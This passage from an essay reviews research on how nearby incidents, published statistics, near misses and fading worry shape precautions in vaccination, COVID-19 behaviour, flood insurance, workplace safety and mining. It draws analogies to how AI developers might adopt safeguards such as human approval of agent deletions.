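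A frightening story doesn't necessarily have the same effect as news of a real outbreak. Oster describes a randomised trial by Nyhan and colleagues, published in 2014, in which parents saw one of several messages about vaccines, including pictures of sick children and a dramatic account of an infant in danger. Neither of these made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate, and the account of the infant increased their fears about side effects. Both messages were salient, but neither described disease near the parents. The results are not directly comparable with Oster's, because the trial measured intentions and Oster measured vaccination.

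### Infants, appointments and other vaccines

The results differ for younger children. In *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization*, Schaller, Schulkind and Shapiro (2017) examined whether infants received their first whooping cough vaccine dose on time (within 75 days of birth). They used national survey records for about 166,000 infants and looked for outbreaks in each infant's state from ten months before birth to two months after. They defined an outbreak as a four-week period in which cases were unusually high for that state. The stricter of their two cut-offs required an average of more than 116 cases a week in California, but little more than one a week in Washington, DC.

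An outbreak raised the share of infants vaccinated on time by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the method. This increase is close to Oster's figure for the largest outbreaks, but because many more infants were late, it represents only 4% to 6% of those who would have missed the deadline. The average effect is also uncertain. With Schaller and colleagues' preferred controls, it was about one percentage point and at most weakly significant.

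The response was much clearer among poorer families. On-time vaccination rose by 3.0 to 3.4 percentage points for infants below the poverty line, and by 4.2 points for those whose mothers had not finished high school. It did not rise detectably among white infants, infants above the poverty line or infants with college-educated mothers. Families in these groups were already more likely to vaccinate on time, so they had less room to improve.

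Oster found that whooping cough outbreaks did not increase other vaccinations, whereas Schaller and colleagues found that they did. Among poor infants, the largest outbreaks raised on-time vaccination by 3.4 points for whooping cough, 3.2 points for polio and 2.8 points for Hib, a bacterial infection. Infants usually get all three vaccines at the same appointment. These early outbreaks did not increase on-time vaccination for vaccines given at other visits, which were hepatitis B, due at birth, and chickenpox and MMR (measles, mumps and rubella), due at 12 to 15 months. Some groups became less likely to get the later vaccines on time, although outbreaks that came when a child was between 3 and 15 months old led to some gains for these vaccines. Schaller and colleagues conclude that the appointment itself is a large part of the burden of vaccination for these families. Once a parent has taken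 time off work and travelled to the clinic, two more injections add little to that burden.

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Oster looked at measles vaccines and at whether children were fully up to date, but did not test polio or Hib separately. Even so, a five-year-old who is behind on several vaccines could catch up on MMR at the same visit as the whooping cough vaccine, and Oster's data showed no sign of this. The results may differ because the studies captured different families. A child with no whooping cough vaccine by age five is more likely to have parents who object to vaccines, and they may have changed their minds about only one disease. An infant whose first dose is two weeks late may just have parents who couldn't get to the clinic.

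A third study found no clear response. Wolf (2014), in *The Impact of the 2011-2012 Pertussis Epidemic on Infant Vaccination*, compared infants in Washington State just before an epidemic with infants a year later, while the epidemic was still going on. The share who were up to date on vaccination rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 5.9. The change was not significantly larger in the worst-affected counties.

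Parents may still have responded to the epidemic, because the interval includes both no effect and the effects reported by Oster and by Schaller and colleagues. Wolf had data from one state at two dates and no similar state for comparison, so anything else that changed over that year could have hidden a response or looked like one. We might also expect a smaller response among infants than among children about to start school, because infants have fewer missed doses to catch up on and their parents face no enrolment deadline. The size of the area may matter too, since a family can live in a state with an outbreak and be hundreds of miles from the nearest patient.

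### Measles in Texas

The response in Texas was much stronger, during a much larger measles outbreak in early 2025. Children normally get their first measles dose at 12 months or later, but infants can have an early one from six months. *Texas measles outbreak may have spurred parents to vaccinate infants* (2025), published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports an analysis by the health data company Truveta of the medical records of Texas children who received regular care. Infants under 12 months received 0.7% of first doses from 2020 to January 2025, and 20.1% in March and April 2025.

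Measles began spreading in west Texas in January, and early vaccination started to rise in February. The CDC did not recommend early doses until 7 March, and then only for infants living in or travelling to the affected counties. Official advice therefore can't explain why the increase began, although it may explain much of what followed. Nina Masters, one of the researchers, told the Texas Tribune (2025) that parents were scared and didn't want to wait until their child was 12 months old. Truveta's *Evaluating recent trends in early measles vaccinations in Texas* (2025) reports that six-month-olds, who had only just become eligible, received 4.3% of all first doses in 2025.

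The 20.1% is a share of doses, not of infants. Even in April, the highest vaccination rate for any age under one was only 10%, among ten-month-olds. Appointments mattered here too, since infants due for a routine check-up in March or April were more likely to get an early dose than those next due in May.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the outbreak being close. The researchers measured vaccination across the whole state, but *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas* (Bi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 413 of the 750 cases by mid-June were in a single county. Many of the families who sought early doses must have lived a long way from most of the patients. They were also exposed to heavy news coverage of the outbreak, which put 99 people in hospital and killed two, according to *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles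 During an Outbreak*. Doctors may also have begun offering early doses without waiting for parents to ask. The medical records show who received a dose, but not who suggested it or why.

In 2019, another outbreak led to similar advice, but only 1.7% of first doses in Texas were early. This suggests that advice alone had a limited effect, and is consistent with parents responding more strongly to an outbreak in their own state. But the two outbreaks also differed in size and publicity. To isolate the effect of distance, researchers would need to compare Texan families who read the same news and received the same advice but lived at different distances from the cases.

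### Near and distant cases in Singapore

Janssen and Shapiro (2020), in *Does Precise Case Information Limit Precautionary Behavior?*, come closer to that comparison, though they measure travel rather than vaccination. They used phone data from more than 10% of Singapore's population to measure how far people travelled on the day after the government announced a COVID-19 case. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the government published the approximate home address of each person who tested positive and the places they had visited. It restricted movement little until mid-March 2020, so most changes in travel were voluntary.

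Singapore has 55 planning areas, grouped into five regions. Each new case in a person's region reduced that person's daily travel by 28 metres. If the case was in their home planning area, the reduction was 61 metres larger, for a total of about 89 metres, or 0.64% of a normal day's travel. A case in the home area also raised the chance that a person stayed at home all day by 0.14 percentage points, while cases elsewhere in the region had no detectable effect on this.

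People also avoided the places where patients lived. After a new case in an area, people from elsewhere became less likely to visit that area and more likely to visit neighbouring ones. Some evidently moved their trips instead of cancelling them, which they could do only because they knew where the cases were.

This study isolates distance better than the others here, because the government announced near and distant cases in the same form, on the same day and with the same detail. But "distant" means a different part of the same region of a small island. Janssen and Shapiro could not measure the response to the national total, because everyone in Singapore saw the same total on the same day.

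A threefold response per case doesn't mean that nearby cases had the larger effect overall. The total response to a group of cases is the number of cases multiplied by the average response to each, and there are usually far more distant cases than near ones. Singapore announced about 250 cases during the study. If they had been spread evenly, each region would have had 50, and each planning area between four and five. For a typical resident, the totals would then be:

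| Where the cases were | Number of cases | Reduction per case | Total reduction in daily travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home area | 4.5 | 89 m | about 400 m |
| Rest of the region | 45.5 | 28 m | about 1,270 m |

With ten distant cases for every near one, distant cases would account for about three times as much of the change in behaviour as near ones, even though each mattered only a third as much. Distant cases account for the larger share whenever they outnumber near ones by more than 89 to 28, or a little over three to one.

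The calculation assumes that the forty-fifth distant case has the same effect as the first, and that the effects add up without fading. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Janssen and Shapiro saw travel partly recover in the days after an announcement, and in Oster's data the response per case fell steeply as outbreaks grew. For the two totals to be equal, the average effect of a distant case would have to fall from 28 metres to about nine while the effect of a near case stayed the same. That could happen if people stopped paying attention after many similar announcements.

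Janssen and Shapiro make a similar extrapolation to estimate how people would have behaved if the government had published only national totals, without the locations of cases. If people had then treated every case in their region as nearby, they would have been much more cautious, travelling about 3 kilometres (20%) less per day by the end of the period. If they had treated every case as distant, they would have been slightly less cautious, travelling about 350 metres more per day.

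The same distinction applies to AI developers. A company could react more strongly to one nearby incident than to any single distant one, and still adopt most of its safety practices because of accumulated news of hundreds of distant incidents.

### A person's own infection

Field studies of vaccination provide little evidence about how people respond to catching a disease themselves, because most people who catch whooping cough or measles have no immediate decision left to make about it. A game can avoid this problem by starting again each week. In *Using Smartphones to Study Vaccination Decisions in the Wild*, Girardini, Stopczynski and colleagues (2024) had 494 students at a Danish university play 12 week-long rounds of a game in which a fictional disease spread by Bluetooth between phones that came close together.

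Players began every round with 100 points, and those with the most points at the end of the study won iPads and fitness trackers. Players who vaccinated lost 10 points and had a 30% chance of side effects, which took away another 30 on average. Players who were infected lost an average of 50. Vaccinated players therefore lost about 19 points on average, so vaccinating was worthwhile for anyone whose chance of infection was above roughly 38%.

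Among players who had not vaccinated, those who lost points to the disease had 6.7 times the odds of vaccinating in the next round of those who escaped it. This would raise a one-in-six chance of vaccinating to about 57%. Among players who had vaccinated, those who suffered side effects were about as likely to vaccinate again as those who did not. The response to infection may be rational, since someone who caught the disease last week may well have learned that they spend a lot of time near other people.

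In Girardini and colleagues' study, players learned only their own results in the first four rounds. In the next four, they also saw what share of the people they had met were infected, vaccinated or still at risk, and in the last four they saw the same figures for all players. None of these figures, as reported at the end of a round, significantly predicted vaccination in the next round.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. For infections among a player's contacts, the estimated odds ratio was 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to about 430, which is compatible with a very strong response in either direction. In some rounds the disease died out by chance, which left players with little to respond to. The order of the conditions was also fixed, and vaccination declined as the weeks passed. If players paid less attention to the figures for all players, boredom after two months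 of play could be the reason.

However, the app updated the figures daily, and players who had not vaccinated on the first day of a round were more likely to do so later when a larger share of people were still at risk. The share in the whole population had a stronger effect than the share among a player's own contacts. But 84% of vaccinations took place on the first day, before any update. Everyone also saw the same population figure on a given day, so the estimate of its effect depends on differences between only four rounds. The game gives good evidence that people respond to their own losses, but little evidence on whether they care more about illness among their contacts or in the population.

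### Illness among friends and family

Khubchandani, Sharma and colleagues asked 1,602 American adults in June 2021 whether they had taken the COVID-19 vaccine and whether any family members or friends had caught the disease (*COVID-19 Morbidity and Mortality in Social Networks*, 2021). Among people who knew nobody who had been infected, 24% refused the vaccine, compared with 6% of those who knew one infected person and 8% of those who knew more than one. After adjusting for education, politics and other characteristics, people who knew nobody infected had 3.2 times the odds of refusing. The odds were 3.6 times as high for people who knew nobody hospitalised with COVID-19, and about 3 times as high for those who knew nobody who had died of it.

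Respondents who knew one person who had fallen ill were much more likely to be vaccinated than those who knew nobody, but knowing several people was not associated with any further increase. This resembles Oster's finding that early cases count for more than later ones. But a survey at a single point in time can't show that a friend's illness led anyone to vaccinate. Some respondents probably took the vaccine before their friend fell ill. People who think COVID-19 is a hoax may also be less likely to get tested, to have friends who do, or to call a friend's bad cough COVID-19. The respondents came from an online platform and were more likely than other Americans to have taken the vaccine.

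### Local news and local numbers

Illness can also seem close because it is on the local news. Many rural Americans get their local television from a city they otherwise have little to do with, and the boundaries between television markets are fairly arbitrary. *The effect of big-city news on rural America during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kim, Shepherd and Clinton, 2020) used this to compare 771 similar rural counties. Residents were more likely to practise social distancing if their television market had been hit harder by COVID-19. The effect was less than half the size of the difference between supporters of the two main political parties, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

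These residents were responding, at least in part, to an outbreak in a city that might be hours away. The finding supports Oster's evidence that what people hear matters as well as where the disease is, and it suggests that distance alone is an incomplete measure of nearness. Local news contains both individual cases and statistics, so the finding doesn't show which had the effect.

A trial in Bangladesh, reported in *How COVID-19 Risk Information Affects Beliefs and Behaviors* (Sardar, 2020), tested the effect of a local statistic without any story about a patient. In July 2020, Sardar surveyed 2,302 migrant workers who had returned home and could not go back to their jobs abroad. Only about 10% said they knew how many COVID-19 cases their district had. Among those who gave a figure or a guess, 65% underestimated it. Sardar told a randomly chosen half of the workers the correct number, along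 with the share of confirmed patients who had died in Bangladesh and worldwide.

People who received the information rated their risk of infection 7.7% higher than the others did, and still rated it 6.2% higher nine to fifteen days later. They also said they intended to be slightly more careful, but in Sardar's follow-up survey they reported taking no more precautions than the others.

This could mean that a number doesn't change people's behaviour even when it describes their own district, but there are at least two other explanations. Most of the workers had thought COVID-19 was deadlier than it was, so the fatality rates were reassuring and may have cancelled out the effect of the case numbers. The workers also had little room for improvement, since about 94% said they already wore masks always or most of the time, and 97.5% said they avoided social gatherings. Nobody in the trial received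 the district's case number without the fatality rates, so Sardar could not test the effect of the case number alone.

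## Why one case can move people more than a rate, and when it moves them less

Parents in the outbreak counties already had access to national figures on whooping cough, yet some vaccinated only after the disease appeared nearby. People may learn something about their own risk from a nearby case, or notice a risk they had ignored. The case may also make the danger seem more common than it is, or leave them open to blame if they do nothing. How people respond to a published figure will depend on which of these explanations applies. Experience can also make people less careful, mainly because most people who face a rare danger find that nothing happens.

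### Learning from a case

How much a case should change someone's mind depends on how much they already know. Suppose two homeowners each think their street has a 10% chance of flooding in any year. One has read 50 years of records, which show five floods. The other is mostly guessing and gives the guess only as much weight as five years of records, in which a 10% chance would mean half a flood on average. If the street floods this year, the first homeowner has six floods in 51 years and should raise the estimate to about 12%. The second has the equivalent of 1.5 floods in six years and should raise it to 25%.

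This is a simple example of Bayesian learning, the standard method for combining new evidence with earlier beliefs. A poorly informed person can therefore be reasonable in reacting strongly to a single case. A published rate summarises many cases, so it should usually move people more than a single case does, unless they doubt that the rate applies to them.

Learning explains some reactions well. *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk* (Gallagher, 2014) describes research by Lucas Davis on communities where the media reported unusually many new cancer cases. House prices fell, and an ordinary learning model could account for the change.

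Oster argues that parents who knew the true risk of whooping cough would not have reacted to outbreaks, because outbreaks generally didn't predict more disease later. But parents who didn't know the true risk could still have been learning from outbreaks. They could reasonably have taken an outbreak as a sign of continuing danger, even if they turned out to be wrong. Learning would also explain why the response per case was larger in small outbreaks, since poorly informed parents learn the most from the first few cases.

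### Noticing the risk at all

Oster's own explanation is that some parents assume there is no risk until they hear of a case. In her model, p is the extra chance of catching the disease that a parent thinks an unvaccinated child faces. C is the perceived cost of vaccinating, as a fraction of the cost of having the disease. The parent vaccinates if:

p > C

A parent who thinks the disease would be 1,000 times as bad as the vaccination has a C of 0.001, and vaccinates if the chance of infection seems higher than one in 1,000. Salience enters through p:

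- If the parent knows of no cases, p = 0.
- If the parent knows of at least one case, p depends on the true risk and the number of known cases.

The first case can therefore raise p from zero to above C in one step. Later cases matter only to parents whose p is still below C.

The model also explains why reassurance about vaccine safety tends to have little effect. If a campaign reduces C from 0.001 to 0.0001, a parent whose p is zero still won't vaccinate. Oster cites several trials that fit this pattern. In one, by Nyhan and colleagues, a message that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism reduced belief in the link but did not change parents' intentions. In another, a video improved hesitant parents' attitudes to vaccines but not their children's vaccination rates. Similarly, a company that sees no chance of an AI agent deleting its data has no reason to require human approval for deletions,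 even if doing so would be almost no burden.

The model fits these facts partly because Oster designed it to, and it doesn't define what counts as knowing of a case. Someone who has read the national count of whooping cough cases knows, in a sense, of thousands. If those cases counted, the national figure alone would raise p above zero. The model has to assume that distant cases don't register with parents, but it doesn't explain why.

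### Judging by what comes to mind

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can lead people who already take a risk seriously to overestimate it. The example doesn't have to be nearby, as long as it is memorable.

Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020), in *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, looked for this effect in Americans' beliefs about COVID-19. People who knew someone who had died of the disease were more likely to overestimate its death rate. Participants also gave higher estimates when the researchers put them under mental strain, which makes people rely more on shortcuts such as availability. But making victims easier to recall, the most direct test, had no significant effect. Abel and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 deaths were already on most people's minds by then. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for availability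 is still mostly indirect.

In another experiment, Abel and colleagues told participants the actual death rate. Most lowered their estimates but still overestimated the risk, even though they called the information relevant and credible.

People may also know a statistic without acting on it. *Which Beliefs?* (Heffetz and Ishai, 2021) collected about 13,900 survey responses from American adults between March and August 2020. Respondents' estimates of the number of infections in their state broadly followed the official count but were about half as high. However, their estimates of the average person's chance of infection over the next month were about 79 times higher than their own predictions of new cases implied.

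The number of precautions that people reported, such as washing their hands more often, was almost unrelated to how many cases they expected. It correlated weakly (0.20) with their perceived chance of infection, but this doesn't show that perceived risk caused the precautions. When Heffetz and Ishai made the question about cases more like the one about chances, the answers were no longer related to the official figures but did correlate with behaviour. Even so, managers who can quote a failure rate may not be using it to make decisions.

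### Blame

A company may also act after an incident without changing its view of the risk. After a rival's AI agent has deleted a customer's data, a manager who still lets agents delete data without approval would struggle to explain a similar loss. A published failure rate gives the same warning, but customers are probably less likely to ask whether the manager had read it.

Some evidence suggests that people assign blame according to results. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and differently from the one who failed. A manager who expects to be judged this way has little to fear from a risky decision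 until something visibly goes wrong. However, the experiment did not test whether fear of blame makes managers more careful.

### When experience makes people less careful

Most people who face a rare danger have never seen it cause harm. Psychologists study how such people choose by comparing decisions from description, in which people read the odds, with decisions from experience, in which they learn the odds by trying the options.

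In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money. The typical student in this second group pressed the buttons about 15 times before each choice.

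One of the six choices resembles a decision about whether to take a precaution. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from the buttons. In the button group, 12 students saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all of them took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took it.

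Across the six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In the button group, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. The outcomes of later presses predicted their choices better than those of earlier ones, which further reduces the influence of rare events because they are unlikely to have happened recently.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent who reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a DTaP dose may be alarmed, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure may be reassured. If the same applies to AI failures, a published rate could make a team that has seen no failures more careful than its own experience would.

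The effect is probably smaller than the original experiment found. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between description and experience was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and much smaller when both were risky. Most decisions about precautions are closer to the first kind of choice. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes them as a choice between a sure loss and a chance of a much larger one.

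Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, attribute almost all of it to sampling error, meaning that small samples tend to contain too few rare events. They reanalysed the original data using prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities. The theory predicted most choices correctly once they replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the odds closely matched what they had seen. On this view, people reason about experience much as they do about descriptions, but from misleading samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even after allowing for sampling error.

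Wulff and colleagues found that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap, but not the only one. People who chose when to stop sampling missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But a gap remained in trials where the frequency people saw was within 10% of the true one. Teams could reduce sampling error by sharing their records of failures, but some may still take rare failures too lightly after going through a complete set of records one by one.

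### One failure in 1,000 deployments

Suppose that an AI system fails badly once in every 1,000 deployments, and that each team using it has seen 200. If failures are independent, the chance that a team has seen none is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Among 1,000 such teams, we would expect roughly the following:

| Failures seen | Number of teams | Failure rate in the team's own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 819 | Zero |
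| One | 164 | 1 in 200, five times the true rate |
| Two or more | 17 | At least 1 in 100, ten times the true rate |

These rates average to the true rate, but no team's own record matches it. Teams with no failures may conclude that there is no risk, although 200 deployments without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1.5%.

Suppose that human approval would prevent the failure, and that the burden of using it for one deployment is 1/2,000 of the harm from a failure. C is then 0.0005 and the true p is 0.001, so under Oster's condition every team should adopt it. But if teams rely on their own records, only the 18% that have seen a failure will. If the burden is instead 1/500 of the harm, C is 0.002 and no team should adopt it, but the same 18% still will. With a published rate, every team would make the right decision in both cases, as long as they believed the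 rate and their own systems were typical.

A team that heard about every failure at ten similar teams, as well as its own, would have an 89% chance of knowing about at least one. But it would probably not hear about the deployments that went well. If it heard of one failure and compared it with only its own 200 deployments, it would again estimate five times the true rate. Teams would need to pool about 3,000 deployments, or the records of 15 teams, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

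### Near misses

A record of failures leaves out near misses, such as an AI agent deleting a database that the team can restore because it happens to have a backup. Near misses can make people less careful.

In another experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, two groups saw the same failure data, and one group also read about near misses. Reading about these particular events led that group to choose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. Expertise may not prevent this effect. Newswise describes later studies in which both professional risk experts and members of the public became less protective after near misses involving floods or hurricanes.

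The effect of a single case depends on how people interpret it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to prepare for a hurricane than people who read about no earlier event. A near miss with visible damage did not have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. A team may therefore draw a different lesson from an incident if it records "backup worked, no data lost" than if it records "agent deleted the live database".

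Much of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, and people may behave differently when the danger is real. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a field study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina. The study found no evidence that this false alarm made people there less willing to evacuate when the second, Fran, approached.

### How a scare fades

Reactions to a real disaster can be strong but temporary. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied US flood insurance between 1990 and 2007, using data on about 27 million annual policies and 643 large floods. After a flood, policies per person in the affected communities rose by up to 9%. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Price changes can't explain this, because the federal government sets the rates and does not raise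 them for a home that has flooded.

These homeowners already had flood statistics. Most communities have decades of records, and the law requires new homeowners to receive a map of the flood risk. They should therefore have learned little from a new flood, and Gallagher found that a learning model using 50 years of records could not reproduce the rise and fall in insurance.

The decline could reflect continued learning rather than forgetting. The poorly informed homeowner in the earlier example, who raised the estimate from 10% to 25%, would return to 10% after nine dry years. A second flood would then raise the estimate only to about 16%, because the homeowner would have more years of evidence. In Gallagher's data, though, the same rise and decline followed repeated floods, as if people were starting again each time. Residents may have forgotten earlier floods, or newcomers may never have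 known about them. Insurance returned to normal faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason.

The reaction also spread through television. Communities that had not flooded, but shared a television market with one that had, increased their insurance by about a third as much as flooded communities did. Within a market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood or on whether the two communities had similar histories of flooding. Availability explains this more easily than learning does, because a flood in a similar place should be more informative.

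Fading worry matters more for precautions that people have to keep up. A child stays vaccinated after the parent stops worrying, but a homeowner can let an insurance policy lapse. Requiring human approval of an AI agent's actions is more like insurance, because a team can drop the requirement once the last incident no longer seems relevant.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may be right, but they lead us to expect different things:

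| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Learning | Teams respond more to failures in systems like their own, and less if they learn that the failure was one among many successful deployments |
| Salience | The first known case has by far the largest effect, and cheaper precautions make little difference before it |
| Availability | A vivid account has more effect than a dull one of the same failure, even if the system was very different |
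| Blame | Teams adopt precautions that outsiders can see, without changing their own estimates of the risk |

A researcher could test for learning by giving every team the same account of a failure, but telling some that it happened once in 1,000 deployments and others once in 100,000. Teams that are learning should respond less to the second version. If both groups respond equally, salience or availability is the more likely explanation. The researcher could then distinguish between those two by looking at what teams believed beforehand. A response mainly from teams that had put the risk at zero would support salience, while it would support availability if teams that already took the risk seriously now overestimate it.

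To test for blame, the researcher could let some teams choose their precautions in private and tell others that customers would see their choice. The researcher could also ask each team to estimate the risk before and after the account, both as an expected number of failures and as a chance of failure, since Heffetz and Ishai found that people's answers to the two kinds of question can differ greatly. A follow-up a year later could compare teams that had kept their staff with teams of mostly new members, to help separate the effects of forgetting from those of turnover.

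## How firms and engineers in other industries respond to accidents

Most AI safety practices are chosen by organisations, whereas vaccination decisions are made by parents for their own children. An organisation also answers to regulators, customers and staff, any of whom may react to an accident before its managers do. Research on workplaces, mines, railways and banks suggests that firms respond to failures elsewhere, especially in their own industry, but much of that response may come from outside pressure rather than a changed view of the danger.

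### When a neighbouring workplace is named

Some of the best evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. In 2009, it began routinely sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) found that publicising one workplace's violations led other workplaces to follow the rules better and have fewer injuries.

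OSHA generally issued a press release when the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, but it never announced these cutoffs. A site with fines of $41,000 is probably much like one with fines of $39,000, except that it is more likely to be in the newspaper. In an earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of sites just above and just below the cutoffs.

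Regional offices didn't always follow the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit near sites just above the cutoff than near sites just below it. If the extra press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 1.7 per visit (0.45/0.26), a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 near sites below the cutoff. The improvement lasted for at least three years.

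By comparison, earlier research found that inspecting a workplace reduces violations at later inspections of the same workplace by 28% to 48%. Firms therefore seem to have responded more to a press release about a neighbour than to an inspection of their own site. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The 2017 draft put the number at 40, but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres that OSHA later inspected. Even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

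Serious accidents fell too. Inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of at least three workers were 47% less frequent near sites just above the cutoff. Routine inspections hardly changed in number, so the drop was not due to OSHA visiting these areas less often.

The estimated effect on violations shrank with distance but was still detectable between 26 and 50 kilometres away, and Johnson could not statistically distinguish the effects at different distances. Sector mattered much more clearly, since the effect in other sectors was about zero at every distance, even within 5 kilometres. This supports defining a peer incident by similarity rather than location. Location may matter even less for AI developers, who can read about an incident anywhere in the world on the day it happens.

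However, most of these press releases were not about accidents. Only about 6% of the inspections with fines near the cutoff followed a death or multiple hospitalisations. Managers probably learned from most of the press releases that a similar firm had been fined heavily for dangerous conditions, not that anyone had been hurt.

### Danger, enforcement or exposure

A manager who read one of these press releases could have learned that a hazard was worse or OSHA more active than they thought, or that violations could end up in the newspaper. Johnson found that violations the press release didn't describe fell at least as much as those it did. If managers were learning about a particular hazard, or about which rules OSHA was enforcing, the described violations should have fallen more.

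The sites named in the press releases also seem to have improved more than sites with almost identical fines and no publicity. Both groups had just been inspected, so learning about enforcement is unlikely to explain the difference. But there were few such sites, and Johnson treats this result as suggestive.

Differences in union strength are a stronger clue to employers' motives. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at similar workplaces nearby in counties where unions were relatively common, but to no improvement where they were less common. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which tend to weaken unions. He interprets this as employers trying to avoid costly demands from workers who had read the news.

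The figure of 3.9 is larger than the overall average of 2.36 violations, so it is probably too high unless workplaces in these counties started with many more violations. Places with strong unions also differ from others in many ways. But simple learning does not easily explain the contrast, because an unguarded machine is just as dangerous where unions are weak.

Customers can apply pressure too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. A former head of OSHA also said that company lawyers reported their clients worried more about press releases than fines. These accounts fit the idea that companies act to avoid blame.

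Firms do learn about enforcement in some settings. Johnson cites research on environmental rules by Shimshack and Ward, who found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. They concluded that companies were responding to the regulator's reputation.

News of a problem can also spread within a company. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* uses inspections that OSHA assigned at random between 2001 and 2010, whereas *Regulation by Shaming* relies on a comparison around a cutoff. One extra inspection reduced the rate of injuries that kept people off work by 2.2% at the company's other sites over the next four years. The effect is small, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the inspected companies were already improving faster than the others.

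### A mine's own deaths and disasters elsewhere

Peter Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* examines fatal accidents at US coal mines between 1983 and 2006. Madsen's university, BYU, reports that the data covered more than 20,000 mines and 938 fatal accidents. A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, but this effect was gone after about five years. A fatal accident at another mine reduced a mine's chance of having one by only 2.5% to 3%.

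A mine's own accident therefore had about thirty times the effect of an accident at another mine. But Madsen estimates that a typical mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, whereas the industry had about 39 a year. If each accident elsewhere reduced a mine's risk by 2.5%, and these reductions compounded, a year of accidents would reduce its risk by more than 60%. The effects probably overlap, so the true figure should be lower. Even so, accidents at other mines may have prevented more deaths overall than a mine's own accidents did, much as distant COVID-19 cases could have changed travel in Singapore more than nearby ones did.

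The 85% figure is also less certain than it looks because it depends on quite rare events. If every mine faced the average risk, we would expect only seven or eight repeat accidents in total in the two years after each of the 938 accidents. We would expect more if the accidents happened mainly at large or dangerous mines, but repeats would still be quite rare.

Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found a very different pattern in underground mines between 2000 and 2014. They compared each mine with itself before and after a death there, and before and after a disaster at another mine in the same state. A disaster is an accident that kills at least five people. The changes in the second year were:

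| Outcome | After a death at the mine itself | After a disaster at another mine in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe accidents | Down 14% | Down 17% |
| Deaths | No clear change | Down 83%, but uncertain |
| Coal produced per hour of work | No clear change | Down 11% |
| Government inspections | Up 23% | No clear change |

After a death at a mine, inspectors visited it more often, but the most serious accidents did not clearly decline. After a disaster elsewhere in the state, mines worked more slowly and apparently more safely, even though inspections did not increase. The number of coal mining managers in the state also rose by more than 40%, which suggests that mines put more people into supervision.

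Gowrisankaran and colleagues warn that their estimate of an 83% fall in deaths may be too large, because their estimates for the years before a disaster were similar. The data also included only five disasters. The falls in productivity and in less severe accidents are more convincing, because neither had clearly begun before the disaster.

This doesn't mean that mine operators care more about their peers' accidents than about their own, because the accidents differed in size. Nearly all the mines' own fatal accidents killed one person, while one of the disasters killed 29. To separate the effect of size from that of distance, the researchers would have had to compare mines that suffered a disaster with their neighbours, but they excluded the disaster mines because the physical damage would also have affected production.

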